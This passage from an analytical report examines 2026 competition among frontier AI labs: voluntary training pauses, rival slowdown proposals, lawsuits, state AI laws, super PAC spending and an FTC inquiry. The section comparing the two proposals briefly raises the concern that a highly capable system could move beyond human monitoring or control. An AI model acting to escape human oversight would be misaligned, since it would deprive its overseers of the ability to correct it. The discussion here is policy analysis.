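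Google may have taken precautions it did not announce. It signed the White House accord, and it held back models for parts of the year. But a pause can't influence rivals who don't know about it. As OpenAI saw it, one competitor had endorsed a slowdown and then overtaken the company.

Meta took a less demanding position from the start. Zuckerberg treated caution as a matter for each company to decide. Meta's delay of a Muse model fits that view, since he did not present it as a response to anyone. Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October, four weeks after he spoke. In November Wang attacked the idea of handing society over to AI, but he proposed no limit on how quickly Meta would develop it.

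xAI made the least effort to match its words. Musk endorsed Amodei's essay and signed the accord, but his lab announced no pause and no embedded evaluator in the months that followed. His company also earns money when Anthropic uses more computing power, so it has reason to welcome its rival's training runs. An endorsement from a lab that is well behind places little burden on it, because a general slowdown would give it time to catch up.

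In an essay on 30 November, OpenAI said that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and that its September pause was one such decision that had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal. Earlier that month, Altman had said he wanted shared safety standards because companies knew too little about how the others developed their models, as Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports.

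Events that autumn supported the complaint, although it could still be an excuse, since a lab that doesn't know its rivals' standards can assume the worst about them. OpenAI stopped work on its best models, and Google gained ground within weeks. OpenAI could not tell whether Google had been less careful or had just not had such an accident, and would not have known how long to pause its own work to match Google.

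### Two proposals on one day

Amodei published his second essay on the morning of 30 November, and Altman and Brockman published theirs later that day. It was the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, so OpenAI probably didn't choose the date in response to Amodei.

| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| What to limit | How fast AI can help build its successors, and models that pass danger thresholds without matching safeguards | How far AI surpasses human intelligence, and progress past thresholds without sufficient safeguards |
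| How to measure it | Thresholds set by a government agency | Perplexity, alongside other tests. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model |
| Who would enforce it | Congress by law, with testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders | They name no enforcement body, and ask every frontier lab to make the same commitment |
| Numbers | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next | None |
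| What the company does now | Delays pretraining by at least six weeks, waits 14 days before using new models for such research, and holds back some releases | Promises to publish its perplexity over time |

Both companies want proof of safety before models become much more capable, and both say that a careful lab loses ground if others carry on. They differ most on what to limit. Amodei would limit the speed of progress, but his plan would eventually allow models far more intelligent than any person if people had enough time to study each one along the way. OpenAI would limit how capable models become, because Altman and Brockman think that even a perfectly obedient system could be beyond human control if nobody understood what it was doing.

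A lab could satisfy either plan while ignoring the aim of the other. Under OpenAI's, it could advance as fast as it liked up to the permitted level. Under Amodei's, it could keep going past the point where people could judge its models' work, as long as it waited between models and satisfied the agency at each threshold. The two proposals would be stronger together, but neither company has adopted the other's.

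Amodei's waiting period could also matter more than it sounds. He compares it to a control rod, which slows a nuclear chain reaction before it runs away. Anthropic finished a new internal model every month or two from July to October. At that pace, if each model had to wait 60 to 90 days before being used for research, its successor would often be finished first, and Anthropic would always be building with older tools. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted is much shorter than the gap between its models, so it delays each new tool but doesn't keep Anthropic permanently a generation behind.

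### Can anyone tell that a pause happened?

Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can confirm Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original plan to start the run in November or will see it begin in January. Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough, so it can end or extend the delay as it likes. It has promised to extend the delay if it is not satisfied with that work by January.

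The blogger concedes that Anthropic probably did delay something. The company said in its prospectus that it had recently delayed pretraining of a new model "for more than a month", and shareholders can sue over false statements in a prospectus. This is the best public evidence for any of the year's training pauses. OpenAI has no prospectus, so the public has only the company's word for its claimed pause.

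METR's staff are better placed to check, because they had access to Anthropic's internal systems from October. Their November report gave the months in which three unreleased models had finished training, so they could presumably date the start of training for the next one. They could presumably also check the 14-day wait, which exempts safety work. Someone has to decide whether a researcher's project counts as safety work, and Amodei suggests that an evaluator could. But he has not said that METR will check, and Anthropic has published no log of which projects use a new model. In the same essay he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", which applies to his own experiment too.

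### Did the pauses cost anything?

Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches replies that Anthropic released everything it had to sell that quarter on schedule, and that investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay was published. That is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay, because an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes at that day's close, which required some funds to buy shares.

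Anthropic has recently gained 29 points a year on its version of Epoch AI's index, so a six-week delay would lose it roughly 3.3 points. That could decide which lab is first, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro led OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro by 2.9 points in November 2025. At the same rate, the 14-day wait would lose Anthropic about 1.1 points. These are upper limits, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while it waits.

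Anthropic probably lost the most by pausing, because it held Mythos back for four months when rivals could not yet equal it, and gave up much of that advantage. OpenAI's September pause was also expensive by its own account. Neither company lost its place among the leaders, and both were back at the top of the rankings in November. The labs can apparently pause for a month or two without falling behind for long, which weakens their argument that competition leaves them no choice. However, the pauses ended before anyone outside could say whether the safety work was finished, which is less reassuring.

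### Do the proposals protect incumbents?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a startup that makes AI videos, objected to Amodei's essay within hours. Freedom Bunker quotes him calling the plan "Skynet with a press office", a reference to the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. He complained that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and keep others out, while nobody would control the officials with the power to stop a model. Tech Trenches similarly argues that Anthropic, which had just raised more than $81 billion, could pay for government testing, resident evaluators and a 90-day wait much more easily than a lab trying to catch up.

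Amodei's proposal would apply only to labs at or near the frontier, so it would not affect most startups, including Le Pogam's. But it would begin to slow a company just as it became a serious competitor, when delay would hurt most. In a race this close, a rule that slows all the leading labs equally also tends to preserve their ranking. That would have suited Google in October and Anthropic in November, when each was ahead.

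Other parts of the plan count against the charge that it favours incumbents. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter rules, and he doesn't want compliance with a federal law to protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, strongly agrees with both positions. A company that mainly wanted protection would usually ask for one national rule and a shield from lawsuits. The charge also can't explain the unilateral delay, which gives rivals time to catch up.

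Critics on the opposite side think the proposals are too weak. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of extreme risks, said that Anthropic is not a safe lab, and more than a hundred people protested outside the company in San Francisco. These critics and Le Pogam can't both be right about how much the plan would restrain the industry.

### Would a common slowdown be a cartel?

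Competitors that agree to produce less, or to improve their products more slowly, may be forming a cartel. Customers usually end up paying more or waiting longer for something better. If the leading labs agreed on a common pace, a customer could fairly ask whether they did it for safety or to spend less on the race. Amodei's request for a waiver from competition law shows that he takes the legal risk seriously. During the Pentagon dispute, OpenAI thought it could not even discuss contract terms with Anthropic.

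The pauses of 2026 don't look like the work of a cartel. The labs stopped at different times and for different reasons, and OpenAI complained that it didn't know what its rivals were doing. Prices fell in November, during Anthropic's delay. Google would have been the cartel's third-largest member, and the cartel couldn't have worked without it, but Google was releasing a new model every week or two.

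Altman argued in September that labs don't need an exemption to begin, because each can write safety cases and invite evaluators by itself. He thought government help was clearly needed only for coordination between countries, and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". But a lab acting alone is exposed to the problem that OpenAI complained about in November, which is why both companies now want common rules.

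The answer to the cartel objection depends on who writes those rules. If Congress or an agency sets a waiting period that every frontier lab must obey, the labs have made no agreement among themselves. A waiver that let the labs settle thresholds in private would be harder to defend, because the public would have to trust them both to set good standards and to follow them. Embedded evaluators could help check whether the labs followed the standards, but not whether the standards were good.

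## Have labs checked one another through courts and lawmaking?

Musk has used the courts most, but in nearly three years of suing OpenAI he has not won an order that changes how the company behaves. Anthropic has had more success backing state laws that OpenAI and Meta lobbied against, although those laws mostly require what Anthropic was already doing.

### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. He left its board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. Early in 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, alleging that they "stole a charity" when they built a for-profit company inside it. He later added Microsoft to the suit, alleging that it had helped them. According to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026), he wanted OpenAI to pay more than $130 billion to its own nonprofit arm, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo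 its 2025 restructuring. Any one of these would have constrained OpenAI more than anything else a rival has tried.

On 18 May 2026, nine jurors in Oakland took about 90 minutes to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* explains that the time limit is three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk filed the federal version of his suit in August 2024, so the first claim was too old if it arose before August 2021, and the second if it arose before August 2022. The jury found that in 2021 he already knew of the conduct he was suing over.

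Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. According to 肖's commentary for Mondaq, jurors were to skip that question if they found that the claims had been filed too late. Musk said he would appeal, and on 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment so he could do so immediately. The judge had not granted it when 肖 wrote several months later.

OpenAI's lawyer called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". The timing suggests that rivalry played a part, because Musk sued within a year of founding his own lab. The jury found that by then he had known about the conduct for more than two years.

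Because of the trial, outsiders now know far more about how OpenAI's leaders behaved. The disclosures included Sutskever's account of the 2023 firing, Nadella's reasons for offering jobs to OpenAI's staff, Brockman's private diaries, and texts in which Musk and Zuckerberg discussed buying OpenAI together. But Altman and Brockman kept their jobs, and OpenAI has not attributed any change in its governance to the disclosures.

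In the part of the case that is still pending, Musk and xAI claim that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing rivals, by licensing OpenAI's technology exclusively to Microsoft and by making Microsoft OpenAI's only supplier of computing power. In June the judge doubted these claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked both sides for fuller arguments. Strong competition therefore makes it harder for one company to sue another for suppressing it.

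OpenAI has countersued, accusing Musk of unfair competition and of interfering with its business. He and xAI denied the accusations in August. The judge has appointed a mediator, who will help her manage the antitrust claims if mediation fails.

Musk's other suits have not changed OpenAI's conduct either. In June a judge permanently dismissed xAI's trade-secret case over hiring (Chen, 2026, *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*). International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that xAI has appealed. xAI also sued Apple and OpenAI over the use of ChatGPT in Apple's devices. Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports that Apple settled on confidential terms, while the case against OpenAI continues.

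### What OpenAI gave up in its restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit that controlled the business would have given up that control and received shares and money for charitable work. OpenAI was in a hurry because SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could reduce its investment if the company had not restructured by the end of 2025.

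OpenAI changed the plan in May 2025 and completed the restructuring that October. It got much of what it wanted, since it could now sell ordinary shares without a cap on investors' returns. In exchange, it accepted several limits:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and appoints the company's directors.
- On safety and security, the directors must put the mission first and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
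- The safety committee that Kolter chairs remained part of the nonprofit and can stop a release.

The Foundation also received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion.

Two rivals had fought the original plan. In December 2024 Meta wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asking him to block it. Meta argued that OpenAI should not be allowed to take assets it had built as a charity and use them for private gain. It also warned that other start-ups might copy the approach, giving early backers a tax deduction and a share of later profits. Meta supported Musk's claim to represent the public's interest. Two months later, a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, but OpenAI's board rejected the offer.

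Meta and Musk both complained that OpenAI was taking a charity's assets, but Zuckerberg and Musk had discussed acquiring those assets themselves. Their texts make it hard to believe that either man was mainly worried about the charity. Meta's arguments could still be right, even though it competes with OpenAI.

Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, deserve most of the credit for the limits. OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and held its charitable assets in California, so either official could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. Bonta's office had already asked OpenAI for information about its plans before Meta wrote to him. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) describes months of tense negotiation between OpenAI and Bonta's office before OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge.

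A coalition of Californian charities had pressed Bonta to protect the nonprofit's assets, and in April 2025 former OpenAI employees and academics published an open letter asking both attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control. When OpenAI reversed its plan the following month, it credited talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general's offices. It did not mention Musk or Meta, though it had good reason not to credit a competitor.

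The rivals probably added some pressure. Musk's suit kept the restructuring in the news and threatened OpenAI with a trial, and his bid gave the officials a price to compare with what the nonprofit would receive. Nobody can say how much either mattered, because OpenAI's value was rising quickly and the Foundation's stake would have risen with it. The limits OpenAI accepted are close to what the civic groups had asked for, whereas Musk wanted the restructuring undone.

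The attorneys general's agreement also weakened Musk's case. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that Gonzalez Rogers was deeply hesitant to undo it. She had earlier refused to halt the restructuring, calling such a request "extraordinary and rarely granted".

Musk's suit may even have made it harder for others to criticise OpenAI. In 2025 OpenAI used the case to subpoena several nonprofits that had criticised it, asking whether Musk had funded them. One was Encode, an advocacy group that had supported Musk's attempt to stop the restructuring and was campaigning for California's SB 53. Encode said Musk did not fund it. A small charity has to pay lawyers to answer a subpoena, so the subpoenas made criticising OpenAI more expensive.

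### Where the labs stood on state laws

California legislators first tried to regulate frontier labs with SB 1047 in 2024. It would have required precautions against catastrophes and let the attorney general sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

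California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed a year after vetoing the broader SB 1047, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. Fines go up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

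The table compares Anthropic and OpenAI, which have disagreed most openly.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Cautious support after amendments | Opposed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed | Lobbied against it, then welcomed it once it was law |
| RAISE Act (2025) | Welcomed the final version and asked for a federal law | Welcomed the final version and asked for a federal law |
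| Federal law overriding state rules | Opposed a ban on state rules as "too blunt" | Wants one national standard |

*OpenAI's president is a Trump mega-donor* lists OpenAI among many companies that fought SB 53. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat labs that already followed European or federal rules as complying with California's. Meta also lobbied against the bill, and both Meta and Google have asked the federal government for a single national rule.

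Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 made it harder for other labs to argue that nobody could build frontier models under such a law. Legislators without technical staff can't easily judge that argument, so it helps them when a competitor is willing to contradict it. This is probably the most useful effect rivalry has had on lawmaking. SB 53 constrains OpenAI and Meta to the extent that it requires reports they would otherwise have skipped. OpenAI had skipped one for GPT-4.1 only months before.

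How much Anthropic contributed is uncertain. Newsom had commissioned an expert report after his 2024 veto, and SB 53 followed much of its advice, so he might have signed the bill anyway. Anthropic gave up little, since it already published a framework and system cards. A rule requiring every company to do what one already does burdens that company least, which is why some officials in the Trump administration accuse Anthropic of using regulation against its competitors. That accusation fits the publishing requirements better than it fits Anthropic's later support for waiting periods, which would slow its own research.

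Federal preemption, in which Congress overrides state laws, matters more to the labs than any single state bill. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. If Congress replaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act with a weak national standard, it would undo Anthropic's successes in California and New York.

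### Money on opposite sides

Both camps therefore spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the largest, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with $100 million from backers including Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. The group supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million.

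Public First, which wants stricter safeguards, took the other side. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave at least $40 million to Public First Action, a group that opposes federal preemption.

OpenAI has denied any part in this. In a June post, it wrote that the Brockmans had given in a personal capacity and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* argues that the post left out the role of Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, in setting up the group. It is therefore unclear how far the contest was between two labs, since Anthropic openly used company money while OpenAI's president used his own.

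Estimates of the spending differ. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) cites a tracker that counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. The NDTV Profit figures may include advertising that the tracker left out.

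The two networks rarely opposed each other in the same race. The table shows the two races in which they clearly did, then some in which only one of them spent much. Most of the figures come from Sataua, and the rest from Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, and UA.News, *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
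|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores came second |
| Florida's 25th District | About $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | About $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), with an allied group | – | Graham lost |
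| Montana's 1st District | About $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | – | Flint lost |
| North Carolina, Democratic primary for a House seat | – | Over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| California, House seat | – | $3 million to a committee for Scott Wiener (Democrat) | Wiener won |

Bores mattered because he had co-written the RAISE Act. Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The two AI networks supplied little more than half of the more than $40 million in outside money spent on the race.

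Other state legislators could still take the defeat as a warning that writing an AI law will draw millions of dollars in spending against them. But Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. These rates mean little because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats who would have won regardless. Some winners also may not support its agenda. The group spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, the new Republican governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose.

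Voters may have influenced politicians more than either network did. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of respondents said AI would harm society more than it helped. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the Democrats' success to anger over data centres. Miller and colleagues report that both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general elections. Musk spent over $445 million on the elections, nearly four times as much as the two AI networks together, but mostly to support Republicans generally rather than to influence the rules for AI.

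Leading the Future also needs less to succeed than Public First does. A federal AI law has to pass the House, get 60 votes in the Senate and survive a possible veto, while opponents have to stop it only once. Equal spending therefore favours the side that wants no law. On preemption the advantage is reversed, because preemption would also need an act of Congress and Anthropic's money helps the side trying to block it.

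### The donation Brockman did not make

The clearest effect of rivalry on election spending came from inside OpenAI. Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), he told staff in the autumn that he no longer planned to, and called the matter "so much of a distraction".

Employees had objected fiercely, especially after the campaign against Bores, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which is based on internal Slack messages. An Arabic summary of that report, Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك".. رئيس "أوبن إيه آي" يرضخ لضغوط* (2026), describes staff warning managers that the donations could drive talented people to competitors such as Anthropic, which they saw as stricter about safety. Some employees had donated to the other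 side. Inc. (2026) cites an analysis that found people listing OpenAI as their employer had given about $220,000 to Bores, Wiener and Rutinel.

This fits Amodei's theory of hiring better than most cases he might cite. Staff named a rival and the conduct they disliked, and they got a result. Brockman gave up something he had pledged to do, so the change went against at least his original preference.

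There are reasons to discount Brockman's decision as evidence. He gave distraction and damage to the company as his reasons, and nobody has shown that the threat of departures to Anthropic weighed more with him than the bad publicity. By then, Leading the Future also had tens of millions of dollars unspent, and its only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, distanced himself from it within weeks. The decision concerned only Brockman's own money and did not change OpenAI's own lobbying. It is still the best evidence that having Anthropic as an alternative employer gave OpenAI's staff some power over their managers, and that this power worked without anyone having to leave.

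### When rivals agree

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less about legislation than they did in 2024. Both welcomed the final RAISE Act after Governor Kathy Hochul brought its text closer to SB 53, and both now ask Congress for binding rules. Altman has also turned against the election spending, saying in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Agreement among the labs can strengthen a check on them. Legislators are more likely to pass a rule that the main companies accept, and a rule binding all of them would address OpenAI's complaint that it cannot see its competitors' standards. But agreement may also leave legislators without their best-informed critic of the industry's position. If Anthropic had sided with OpenAI on SB 53, nobody with experience running a frontier lab would have contradicted the industry's objections.

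Rival labs have also found common ground on California's SB 813, which illustrates the problem. The bill, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have the state license private organisations to assess AI models. In its original form, a developer whose model passed would have gained some protection if someone injured by the model sued. The idea has attractions, since private assessors could hire experts at salaries a state agency can't pay and could update their standards quickly.

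But labs can like such a system for reasons unrelated to safety. If they choose and pay their assessors, the assessors may compete for their business by being lenient. Anthropic's payments to Accenture show how easily that relationship can arise. Protection from lawsuits would also remove one of the pressures that Askell and colleagues thought kept drug companies careful. Whether rivals' support for a licensing scheme is good news depends on who picks the assessor and what a developer gets for passing.

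A useful test is whether an agreed rule makes any lab do something it would rather not. SB 53 made slower labs publish documents, which is a small burden. The limits that Amodei and Altman proposed on 30 November would be a much larger burden, but their proposals differ, and each company has so far asked for the version closer to its own plans. Stated agreement also needs checking against spending. In October, OpenAI's executives were calling for federal safety rules while a group Brockman had funded was still supporting candidates who opposed such rules.

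### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American competition and consumer-protection law. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. If so, the accident did not prompt the inquiry, though it will have given investigators more to ask about.

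Nothing public suggests that a rival prompted the FTC inquiry either. Companies complain to the FTC about competitors, usually in private, so a complaint is possible. But the inquiry covers the whole industry, and a lab that asked for it would have exposed its own files to investigators. The inquiry is best treated as a check that would exist without competition.

Unlike a rival, the FTC can demand internal documents from every lab at once and sue a company for deceiving the public. That might allow it to enforce some of the labs' voluntary promises, if a company claimed to follow a safety framework and did not. The same power gives labs a reason to promise less, though most had already loosened their frameworks before the inquiry became public.

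The FTC must also keep most of what it collects confidential. It could compare how long each lab tests a model before letting its staff use it, but OpenAI would not find out how Google's tests compared with its own unless the FTC published its findings or took someone to court.
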